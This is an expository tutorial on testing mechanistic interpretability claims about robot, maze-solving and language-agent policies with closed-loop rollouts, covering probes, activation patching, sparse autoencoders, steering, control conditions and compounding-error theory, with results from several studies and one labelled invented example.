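# Testing interpretability claims about sequential decision-makers with behavioral rollouts

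## What a rollout is and why one forward pass may not settle a claim

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, whereas ordinary testing measures only its outputs. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read the intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers record and alter activations to arrive at mechanistic claims, which are statements about which internal computation produces a behavior. A typical claim is "This direction in the activations encodes the object the robot has to fetch."

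Most interpretability methods were developed for models that give one answer to one input, such as image classifiers. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and language agents (language models that work on a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results) differ because each output helps determine the next input. This complicates the methods, but it also allows a test that isn't possible with a classifier. Researchers can change something inside the model, let it act from the beginning of a task to the end, repeat this many times, and count the outcomes.

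### The loop, open and closed

A person setting the temperature of a shower feels the water, turns the tap a little, and feels the water again. The warmth they feel is the observation, the turn of the tap is the action, and whatever converts observations into actions is the policy. The pipes and the boiler are the environment, which enters a new state after each turn and supplies the next observation. If the person turns the tap too far, the next observation is scalding water, a situation that a more careful person would never have faced.

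For AI agents, the policy is the trained model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for language agents roughly as follows. At step $t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current observation in a form the model can process and $h_t$ is the memory of earlier steps. The environment then moves from state $\mathcal{E}_t$ to $\mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t)$ and returns a new observation. A forward pass is one computation of the network, from one input to one output. A rollout is one run of the policy in an environment, from a starting state to the end of the episode, and it usually takes many forward passes. The success rate is the share of rollouts that pass the environment's own test for completing the task.

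A rollout is closed loop: the agent's actions determine its later observations. In an open-loop test, researchers score the model on recorded inputs, and its outputs change nothing that comes later. The shower version would be to play someone a recording of another person's shower and ask, moment by moment, which way they would turn the tap. Their answers might match the recording very well. The recorded water gets no hotter or colder either way. (Control engineers use "open loop" for a controller without feedback, such as a boiler on a timer. In work on trained policies the phrase usually describes a way of scoring.)

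An experiment on a cheap robot arm shows how much the two kinds of test can disagree. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He scored 82 trained versions on 25 recorded demonstrations that none of them had trained on, measuring the average gap between the policy's commands and the human demonstrator's. He then compared these scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm from an earlier study of the same policies. The version with the lowest error on the recordings used Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. That version succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% of the 110 the arm never left its rest pose. The recordings could not expose this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

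Some of that reversal is an artifact of the different horizons, since errors grow with distance into the future and Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps at a time and one of its rivals over 100. But SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ shared a 50-step horizon, and after training on 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11) while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that open-loop scoring assumes the robot never leaves the range of situations in the data. A robot that acts on its own outputs soon leaves that range. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of robots that learn by imitation, adds that a small error can change later camera images, object positions and contacts. It also notes that a policy can score badly for a sound grasp, because the recorded action may be only one of several good ones.

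Open-loop measures can still be useful. Among the rollouts in which the arm did move, SmolVLA's error on the recordings predicted its success well (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports an open-loop measure that predicted the closed-loop success of diffusion policies on one task, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 16 policies. However, the policy that looked most robust in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop. The prediction also relied on a curve fitted to other policies' rollouts, so it still required closed-loop testing.

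### Five tools that produce mechanistic claims

The tools below were all developed before they were used on agents. In its basic form, each measures something about a single forward pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them at length.

A saliency map shades the parts of an input according to how much they matter to the output. The common method computes a gradient for every pixel, which is how much the output would shift if that pixel changed very slightly. The map measures the sensitivity of one output to one input, but doesn't show what the network does in between. Some versions are unreliable even as measures of sensitivity. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the maps were insensitive to the model's parameters.

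A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether the gripper is holding anything, from a weighted sum of one intermediate layer's activations. High accuracy on new examples means that the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that probes work better on later layers, even though a later layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer before it, so accuracy must partly reflect how easily the information can be read. A probe cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the same property, because the researcher adds the probe and the model runs identically without it.

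Activation patching is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows. The researcher runs the model on an input $x$, but overwrites the activations of some component $S$ with values $\tilde{h}_S$, usually taken from a run on a different input. The effect is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ is a score computed from its output, such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A large difference means that the component matters to this output. The method needs a fixed run to compare against, and Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents take this away: after every action the context has grown and the environment has changed, so no two steps share a comparable baseline.

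Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active and $D$ turns that list back into activations. The squared term penalizes a poor copy, and the other term penalizes heavy use of the directions. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers typically name it after the inputs that activate it most. For one forward pass, the SAE gives the active features and their strengths, along with a measure of how good the copy is.

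That last measure can mislead. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. At one layer of the model OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but when its copy replaced the original activations during rollouts, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. The same substitution in the other model, $\pi_{0.5}$, left success above 95% at every layer tested, so copy quality alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

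Steering pushes a model's behavior in a chosen direction while the model runs. The simplest way is to add a vector to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often the average difference between activations recorded under two contrasting behaviors. In a single forward pass, the researcher measures how much the output changes. Steering can also check a probe. If steering along the probe's direction changes behavior as the probe's label predicts, that is some evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

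### Judging a word and judging a motor command

These one-pass measurements often suffice for language models, because the output can be interpreted on its own. A model asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in outputs "Paris", and if the question names the Colosseum instead, it outputs "Rome". If a patch deep in the network also changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the experimenter can see the effect directly in the next word. Aghzal and colleagues use this example to illustrate the kind of clean result they could not get from a web-browsing agent.

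OpenVLA, by contrast, writes each motor command as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. If an intervention shifts one token by three values, that shift alone doesn't show whether the intervention changed the robot's goal or speed, or added a wobble that the next command will correct. Moving a centimeter to the left is harmless in mid-air but can ruin the task just above the rim of a cup. As Jin and colleagues write, a VLA produces "a semantic outcome only after many correct downstream steps".

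The difference is one of degree, and language models lose their advantage as their tasks get longer. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a computation through a language model explain a single token. Behavior that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyze. Chaduvula et al. (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, likewise say that mechanistic methods focus on a single inference step. A language agent's click on a link is easy to identify, but whether it was a good choice depends on the pages that follow. Grading every step separately and adding up the scores does not help much either. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) observes that a failed run may contain many sound steps, and that an apparently successful one may include lucky recoveries from bad decisions.

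### Three questions that are easy to run together

A claim such as "this direction encodes the goal" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test:

1. Is the information present in the activations?
2. Does it change the next action?
3. Does it change what the agent ends up doing?

Probes and SAE features can give evidence that information is present in an agent's activations. Patching or steering on a recorded observation can give evidence about how those activations affect the next action, and a saliency map gives a hint about how that action depends on the input. Recorded data is enough for all of these methods, and rollouts are needed only to test claims about what the agent ends up doing.

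Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, put all three questions to robot policies. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction so that it named a different object, one in plain view and within reach. On presence the result was as good as it gets: in the two VLAs they probed, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, a linear probe recovered the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy. The new instruction also shifted the action predictions that they read out from intermediate layers in all four policies they studied. (These readouts are a diagnostic and do not equal the commands the robot finally executes, so they answer the question about the next action only approximately.)

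Yet in rollouts the policies mostly went for the old object, and this failure had prompted the other two tests. In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and the old one in 86.5%, while the other three policies went for the new object in less than 2%. On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the new object in 10.8% of trials and the old one in 80.8%. Anyone who had seen only the probe's result would have concluded that the policy had understood the instruction, and the shifted predictions would have seemed to confirm it. But the shift showed only that the predicted commands differed, not that they led toward the right object.

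A failure of this kind could mean that the policy doesn't use the information in its network, or that it does but something else overrides it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these possibilities for $\pi_{0.5}$ by moving an object without changing the instruction. The attention weights for the object's name, which control which image regions feed into the processing of that word, followed the object to its new place, but the arm usually went to the old one. They then blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time, and ran 200 episodes for each condition. The gripper closed on the moved object in 29 episodes with neither route blocked, 0 with the route through the image blocked, and 64 with the direct route from instruction to action blocked. So the policy does use the object's current location, but a habit tied to the wording of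 the instruction often overrides it. Establishing this required running whole episodes with the interventions in place, because neither the attention maps nor rollouts of the unaltered policy could separate the two explanations.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, turn this reasoning into a rule: "we use rollouts as our ground truth for any claims about mechanism". They count an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it produces the same effect when they intervene on it and let the robot act. They had good reason to be strict, because they found that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in policies whose behavior was largely unaffected by it.

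The phrase "ground truth" is contested. A rollout records behavior, and Barez and colleagues stress that two models may behave identically while using radically different computations. Jin and colleagues, who also use rollouts to test their features, concede that their interventions "cannot cleanly isolate causal variables".

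## How a mechanistic claim becomes a rollout experiment

To test a mechanistic claim with rollouts, a researcher first specifies which activations it concerns, in which layer, and how they are supposed to affect the agent's behavior. She then derives a prediction that would probably fail if a rival explanation were true. She picks an intervention and a measure of behavior, runs the altered policy alongside matched controls, and compares the outcomes. The controls are interventions of the same size and in the same place, but without the content claimed to matter. Deriving the prediction is harder than it looks because almost any large edit makes a robot fail, so "the robot will fail" fits nearly every explanation equally well.

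### Predictions that separate explanations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. One layer about halfway through its network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The activations in 11 of these channels seemed to follow the cheese. Seeing the agent change course after those channels were overwritten would have been weak evidence that they tracked the cheese, since overwriting channels that tracked the walls might also change its course.

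The researchers replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. If the channels track the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's choice, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere often should. They looked at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, the region that always held the cheese during training. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at that square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40% when they differed. The gap supports the claim, though the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information about the maze.

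Grant and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with a real robot arm. When they fed a policy activations recorded during another task, the arm carried out that other task's movements. The activations might have specified which object to fetch, or only where to reach. Both would produce the same movement as long as the object stayed where it had been during the recording, so they moved it by 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position.

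### The effect on an episode and the effect on an action

Let $Y$ be the outcome of one rollout, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. It depends on the starting state $s_0$, on the policy's random choices $\xi$, on random events in the environment $\eta$, and on whether the intervention $I$ is in place. A rollout experiment estimates

$$\Delta(I) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\xi,\eta}[Y_I] - \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\xi,\eta}[Y_0],$$

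the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it.

The average result depends on which starting states the episodes cover. In one large set of runs, Grant and colleagues had 50 episodes per task, but their software started all 50 from the same state, so the results average over the policy's randomness but hardly at all over object layouts. In one of their experiments, Jin and colleagues used only starting states from which the unaltered policy succeeds. This makes damage easy to see, but it can't reveal an edit that repairs failures. An average can also hide opposite effects. If an edit rescues a fifth of the episodes and ruins another fifth, $\Delta$ is zero. Researchers can check for this by running both conditions from the same starting states.

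Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* by writing an episode as a causal model whose variables are the states, actions and rewards. The intervention adds a small random shift $\delta A_t$ to each action before the environment executes it, and the outcome is the total reward, $Y = \sum_t R_t$. An edit to the activations fits the same scheme but intervenes one stage earlier, before the network outputs the action. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) notes that such an edit affects future observations as well as the current action.

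A cheaper quantity needs no environment at all:

$$\delta(I) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim R}\big[d(\pi_I(o), \pi(o))\big].$$

Here $R$ is a set of recorded steps, $o$ is the policy's full input at one of those steps, and $d$ measures how far apart two actions are. The researcher runs the network on each step with and without the edit, then averages the differences between the two actions.

Either quantity can be large while the other is small. An edit that makes the agent wobble may give a large $\delta$ but leave $\Delta$ near zero if later commands correct the wobbles. An edit that matters only at one fork in the road gives a small $\delta$, because most recorded steps are nowhere near the fork, but it may still determine where the agent ends up. Like any open-loop score, $\delta$ also leaves out situations that the recordings don't contain.

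Mini and colleagues also scored whole paths by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a target square. In 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel to point at the target and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The geometric mean makes short and long routes comparable, but it is a per-step figure. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a 20-step route without leaving it is $0.695^{20}$, or about 0.07%. The agent might still reach the target after some detours, and the simplest way to measure how often is to run rollouts.

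### Replacing, scaling and adding

Activation injection replaces a policy's activations with those recorded in another episode, step by step, during a rollout. If $A$ is the recorded episode and $B$ the new one, then at every time step $t$

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} \quad \text{for each chosen layer } \ell,$$

and the rest of the forward pass runs as usual. Some practical choices hide in this formula. Where the two episodes' inputs differed in length, Grant and colleagues overwrote only the positions that hold the next 50 actions and left the image and instruction positions alone. When the new episode outlasted the recording, injection stopped and the policy continued unaltered, which happened in fewer than 5% of their cross-task episodes. Injection is good for finding out whether a layer carries a behavior. It replaces everything there at once, though, so it cannot identify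 the part of the activations responsible.

To test a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, the researcher computes the feature strengths $z$, multiplies the chosen ones by a factor $\alpha$ to get $z'$, and adds only the resulting difference to the original activations:

$$z'_i = \alpha z_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad h' = h + D(z') - D(z).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the features in the set $S$, and $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing. With the usual linear decoder, the edit adds $(\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$ to $h$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, so multiplication can weaken or strengthen an active feature but cannot switch on an inactive one. The more obvious edit, $h' = D(z')$, would also discard whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and in OpenVLA that loss alone ruined nearly every rollout.

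Adding a direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$, doesn't have that limit. Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" by recording activations with the agent at the start of a maze containing cheese, then subtracting the activations recorded in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha = +1$) had no effect. If the vector controlled the agent's interest in cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to head for the cheese, so the asymmetry counts against that interpretation. They found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the agent's view, which may be all the vector does.

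### Once, throughout, or at varying strength

A policy can recover from an edit at a single step, but an edit that lasts the whole episode gives it no chance to recover and may push the agent into states it would otherwise rarely visit. Jin and colleagues compared several edit durations by zeroing one selected feature in the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates motor commands, using 12 tasks with 15 starting states each.

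| When the feature was off | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| 30 steps, earlier in the episode | 58.3% |
| Last 30 steps before usual completion | 71.1% |
| Last 10 steps before usual completion | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps, random feature instead | 91.7% |

The claim that the feature matters for finishing the task would look strong in some rows and weak in others. The researchers chose the earlier window because the feature's activation was high there, so it differs from the later windows in more than timing.

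The strength of the intervention also affects the result. Grant and colleagues blended live and recorded activations, $(1-\alpha)h_{\text{live}} + \alpha h_{\text{recorded}}$, and ran 35 episodes at each of five values of $\alpha$. At 0.25, only 4 episodes followed the recorded task, but success at the robot's own task had already dropped from 34 episodes to 19. At 0.5, 34 episodes followed the recorded task. If they had tested only 0.25, the intervention would have looked like general damage, while testing only at full strength would have missed that damage comes before redirection.

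The strength can also vary within an episode. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first held ten motion-related neurons in OpenVLA at a constant high value. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success fell from 71.4% to 27.4% when they tried to raise the arm and to 1.8% when they tried to speed it up. They then let a controller set the strength from the error $e_t$, the gap between the desired and the actual height or speed:

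$$\alpha_t = K_P e_t + K_I \sum_{k \le t} e_k + K_D (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and its latest change. With this controller, success stayed at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. But the arm's average speed also stayed within 0.6 cm/s of the unaltered policy's in all four groups of tasks, so the controller may have preserved success mostly by steering very little. (On a second benchmark it did raise the speed, from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, without a loss of success.)

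Feedback also complicates testing a claim, because the edit now depends on how the episode is going. This makes the controller a second policy acting through the first. A fair control condition would attach the same controller to randomly chosen neurons.

### What to count

Task success is the easiest measure because the environment already computes it, but a failure can have many causes. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions into $\pi_{0.5}$, success fell from 95% to 30% in one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another. A similar drop after injecting a meaningful direction would therefore not be evidence that the direction's content mattered.

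A policy can also behave differently and still complete the task. Jin and colleagues zeroed features in OpenVLA and measured how far the gripper strayed from its path in the matching unaltered rollout. In pairs where both rollouts succeeded, the gripper strayed by an average of 4.47 cm when they zeroed features selected because their activation changed at key moments of the task, and 1.84 cm when they zeroed random features.

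Similarity to a reference trajectory gives a finer picture. Grant and colleagues compared each action of an injected episode with the actions from the recorded task $A$ and from the robot's own task $B$:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^B).$$

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The override rate is the share of steps with $\Delta_t > 0.05$, excluding near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05. For the robot policy X-VLA, 60% of steps were near-ties, and including them in the total lowers the rate from 99.8% to 39.5%.

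A step-by-step cosine also does not measure where the arm goes. Dynamic time warping compares whole paths, stretching and compressing time to find the best match. On long tasks, 95.8% of injected episodes were closer to the recorded task by cosine, but 45.8% were closer by time warping. Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to episodes that injection cut short, which distorts the comparison of shapes. This explanation is plausible, but the figures come from only 24 episodes.

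When a claim names a specific event or distance, measuring it is the most direct test. If a feature supposedly controls how high the robot lifts a bowl, the researcher can measure the height of the lift. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature by half, the lift rose by 6.1 cm on average, and all 30 rollouts still succeeded.

Babu and colleagues point out that even a simple quantity like height must be measured carefully. Average height drops whenever the robot grasps something near the table, and maximum height may only reflect where the arm started. Average speed also drops during a grasp, because the arm barely moves. For height, they instead add up how far the arm is above a threshold over the whole trajectory, but this total can also mislead. In X-VLA, a constant edit raised the total from 162 to 627, although the arm's average height and 95th-percentile height both fell. This is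 probably because success also fell, from 59% to 25%, and failed episodes run longer, which gives them more time to add to the total.

### Controls

An edit can test a claim only if the policy uses the edited activations. Researchers read and overwrite activations with a hook, a piece of code attached to a named part of the network. Some policies bypass that part when computing their actions. SmolVLA runs the inner components of each layer directly and skips the layer's outer wrapper, so Grant and colleagues had to attach their hooks further inside. Jin and colleagues left out the last layer of $\pi_{0.5}$'s vision-language component because the policy discards that layer's final output, so no edit there can affect the arm.

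A hook that writes the activations back unchanged should not alter behavior. Grant and colleagues ran this check and got a cosine of 1.0 between the actions with and without the hook, which they took as confirmation that the policy could register their edits. But a hook on an array the policy never uses would also pass. The check also needs a deliberately destructive edit, which should change behavior. Their results with ACT, a small policy without language input, show why. Injecting another task's activations left ACT's actions bit-for-bit identical, and the researchers rightly concluded that ACT could not serve as evidence about injection. Injection did change behavior in the other five policies, so those hooks worked.

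The next control is a random direction scaled to the length of the recorded activations. Grant and colleagues drew a new direction at each forward pass, and the resulting movements resembled the recorded task about as often as chance would predict. This control isn't a perfect match, because a direction redrawn at every pass changes erratically from pass to pass, unlike the recorded activations.

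Activations from another task are a closer match because they have a natural structure and differ only in content. In a separate experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction to $\pi_{0.5}$ with meaningless filler and added a direction computed from the true instruction. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes. It did so in 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction of equal size, and 2 with another task's direction.

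Controls sometimes weaken a result by reproducing much of the effect. Jin and colleagues found a feature whose amplification made the robot lift a milk carton higher than usual, but amplifying a random feature by the same factor raised it about as much. In another test, they suppressed a selected feature in $\pi_{0.5}$ and success fell from 99% to 77%. Edits of equal size lowered success to 89% along a direction chosen from 64 random ones, and to 79.5% along a principal component, a direction in which the activations vary a lot.

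Some controls test one feature of the intervention. Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps to see whether their order mattered. With the steps shuffled, 87% of episodes still followed the recorded task, compared with 100% in the original order, so most of the effect evidently doesn't depend on their order.

Random noise also affects the rollout. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces its actions by gradually refining noise. If the injected activations come from one episode and the noise from another, the difference between the two noise samples ends up in the motor command. In a direct check, this error was two to four times as large as the action itself. Grant and colleagues reused the original noise on the real arm but not in their simulations, so the simulated rollouts contain a disturbance unrelated to the claim being tested.

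It also helps to know how large the effect could have been. Mini and colleagues moved the actual cheese to each target square, which attracted the agent more strongly than any of their edits did. They concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent walks through mazes with an east wing and a west wing. One wing has the exit, and the other has a locked door at the same distance from the start. The agent sees the maze from where it stands and can turn left, turn right or walk forward. A linear probe finds a unit-length direction $v$ in the agent's activations that predicts the exit's wing with 97% accuracy. A researcher claims that the agent uses this "exit direction" to choose a wing.

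She considers two rival explanations. Any push of this size might confuse the agent, or $v$ might encode "turn left at the first junction", which coincided with a western exit because every recorded run began at the south entrance.

For each of 200 test mazes, she records a run from the south entrance with the exit and the locked door swapped. During the test rollout, she replaces only the part of the activations that lies along $v$ with its recorded value:

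$$h'_t = h_t + (v \cdot h_t^A - v \cdot h_t)\,v.$$

As a control, she makes a change of the same size along a random direction, which she draws once per maze. Half of the test rollouts start from the north entrance, where left and right are reversed. Before starting, she checks that writing the activations back unchanged reproduces the baseline and that setting them to zero does not.

| Condition (200 rollouts each) | Reached the exit | Reached the locked door | Neither |
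|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 184 (92%) | 6 (3%) | 10 (5%) |
| Injection along $v$ | 40 (20%) | 124 (62%) | 36 (18%) |
| Random direction, equal size | 96 (48%) | 14 (7%) | 90 (45%) |

Injection lowers the success rate by 72 percentage points, but the random direction lowers it by 44, so much of the drop could come from any push of this size. Arrivals at the locked door separate the explanations better. They rise by 59 points with injection and by 4 with the random direction, which leaves 55 points that depend on the content of $v$.

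The turning explanation also fails. If $v$ meant "turn left", agents starting from the north would have turned toward the real exit. Instead, 60 of the 100 runs from the north ended at the locked door, compared with 64 of the 100 from the south.

The recorded-step measure would not have shown any of this, because both edits change the most likely action on 8% of 5,000 steps from the baseline rollouts. The edit along $v$ mostly changes actions at the junctions where the agent chooses a wing, while the edit along the random direction changes them at scattered points in the corridors, where the agent walks into a wall, gets the same view again, and often walks into the wall again.

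When the researcher moves the real exit to the other wing, the agent goes there in 92% of rollouts. Injecting along $v$ sends it to that wing in only 62%, so the network probably has some other source of information about where the exit is.

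## How errors and effects build up or fade over an episode

In the invented maze, an edit along a random direction changed the most likely action on only 8% of the recorded steps, yet success fell from 92% to 48%. A few changed actions can lower success that much because each one affects the policy's later observations. Suppose a robot arm drifts a centimeter to the left. The next camera image is slightly unlike those in the training data, and the policy's commands tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar images, so the arm drifts further and the images become less familiar still. In imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, researchers call this compounding error. But the same loop can also shrink a deviation, because the policy may respond to the new image by moving the arm back on course.

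### One mistake in a hundred steps

In the simplest model, every error is fatal and independent of the others. If the probability of an error at each step is $p$, an episode of $T$ steps is error-free with probability $(1-p)^T$. Over 300 steps, the cap Grant and colleagues set on their episodes, an error rate of 1% leaves about 5% of episodes error-free, while a rate of 0.1% leaves about 74%. On recorded steps the two policies would look almost the same, with 99% and 99.9% of their actions correct.

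Real errors aren't independent, though. Some starting states are harder than others, so errors cluster in some episodes. Suppose a policy never errs from half of its starting states and errs on 2% of steps from the other half. Its average error rate at the first step is still 1%, but about half of the episodes stay intact instead of 5%. Dependence within an episode can also cause more errors. A slip that is harmless in itself may leave the arm in a position where another slip is more likely, and then an error rate measured on clean recordings is too low.

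Most errors aren't fatal either. Let $e_t$ be the arm's distance from its intended path, $b$ the new error at each step, and $\lambda$ the share of the old deviation that carries over:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + b.$$

With $b$ at 1 mm and $\lambda = 0.9$, the deviation levels off at 1 cm. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 30 cm after 300 steps. With $\lambda = 1.05$, the formula gives about 45 kilometers after 300 steps, but the arm will have hit something long before then. All three cases add the same new error per step and differ only in how the policy and the environment respond to an existing deviation. A policy that steers back toward its path has a $\lambda$ below 1, at least for small deviations. That is presumably why OpenVLA could still finish its tasks in rollouts where an edit had moved the gripper several centimeters off its usual path.

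### What imitation-learning theory predicts

The classic result on compounding error is from Ross and Bagnell (2010). Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state it in a general form. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps on which the trained policy $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, measured on states that the expert visits. If an episode has $H$ steps and a total reward of at most $R$, the expected reward $J$ satisfies

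$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R H \varepsilon.$$

The chance that the policy departs from the expert at some point in the episode is at most $H\varepsilon$, and once it has departed it can lose at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $H\varepsilon R$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the bound is $\varepsilon H^2$, so doubling the length of an episode quadruples the possible loss. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the bound is $H\varepsilon$. At an error rate of 0.1% over 300 steps, success can then fall by at most 30 percentage points, slightly more than the 26 lost in the simple model. At 1% the bound is 300 points, which is uninformative because success can't fall by more than 100.

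Ross and Bagnell showed that the worst case can occur in an environment with only three states. It requires mistakes that the policy cannot undo. Foster and colleagues measure how recoverable mistakes are with a parameter $\mu$, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right afterwards. When $\mu$ is small, a training method called DAgger reduces the growth from quadratic to linear. DAgger lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. When one wrong action can lose the reward for the whole episode, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and the quadratic growth returns.

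Foster and colleagues also found slower growth for plain copying, where the learner cannot consult the expert during training. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner could in principle represent the expert exactly and uses one policy for all time steps, and that training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the expert's action. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the reward lost relative to the expert then grows linearly with $H$ when every step earns a reward, and does not grow when the total reward has a fixed cap. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen with longer episodes. However, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random.

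That result concerns the errors left after training, and an edit to the activations adds errors that training could not have removed. The older inequality is more useful here because its proof works for any pair of policies, so the unaltered policy can take the expert's place and the edited one the learner's. For policies that always take their most likely action, $\varepsilon$ is then the share of steps in unaltered rollouts on which the edit changes the action, and $H\varepsilon$ limits how far the success rate can move. In the maze, with 8% of actions changed, the limit passes 100 percentage points after 13 steps. Recorded steps could guarantee a loss of less than one point over 300 steps only if the edit changed fewer than one action in 30,000.

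Counting changed actions doesn't work for motor commands that vary continuously, since nearly any edit changes all of them a little. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such commands, error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode when expert and learner are both simple policies, even if the system's dynamics are stable. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. If the system may be unstable, as with $\lambda = 1.05$ above, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in general. If the dynamics are stable, demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations prevent it, even with plain copying. By the same reasoning, an edit of a given size should do more damage in a policy trained on near-identical demonstrations than in one whose training data included small deviations and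 their corrections.

### Near-perfect copies that fail

OpenVLA's collapse when it ran on a sparse autoencoder's copy of its activations is a concrete case of small errors doing great damage. Jin and colleagues tested such copies at several layers of both their policies, using 10 rollouts for each of 40 tasks:

| Policy and layer | Variance captured by the copy | Success with original activations | Success with the copy |
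|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, motor part, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The copy at layer 16 of OpenVLA captures the most variance of any in the table, but the robot never completed a task with it. The copy in the motor part of $\pi_{0.5}$ misses about forty times as much of the variance and did no visible harm. An unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 31 with several random seeds and tested them on one group of tasks, success averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, against 76% without the copy.

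Part of the problem is that variance captured mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that decide whether a grasp succeeds. The measure also squares lengths, so even at 99.9%, the typical error is about 3% as long as the activations' typical deviation from their mean. There is some evidence that the lost part matters. On one group of tasks, a linear probe predicted success or failure with 97.6% balanced accuracy from OpenVLA's original activations, averaged over a rollout, but with only 79.4% from the SAE's features.

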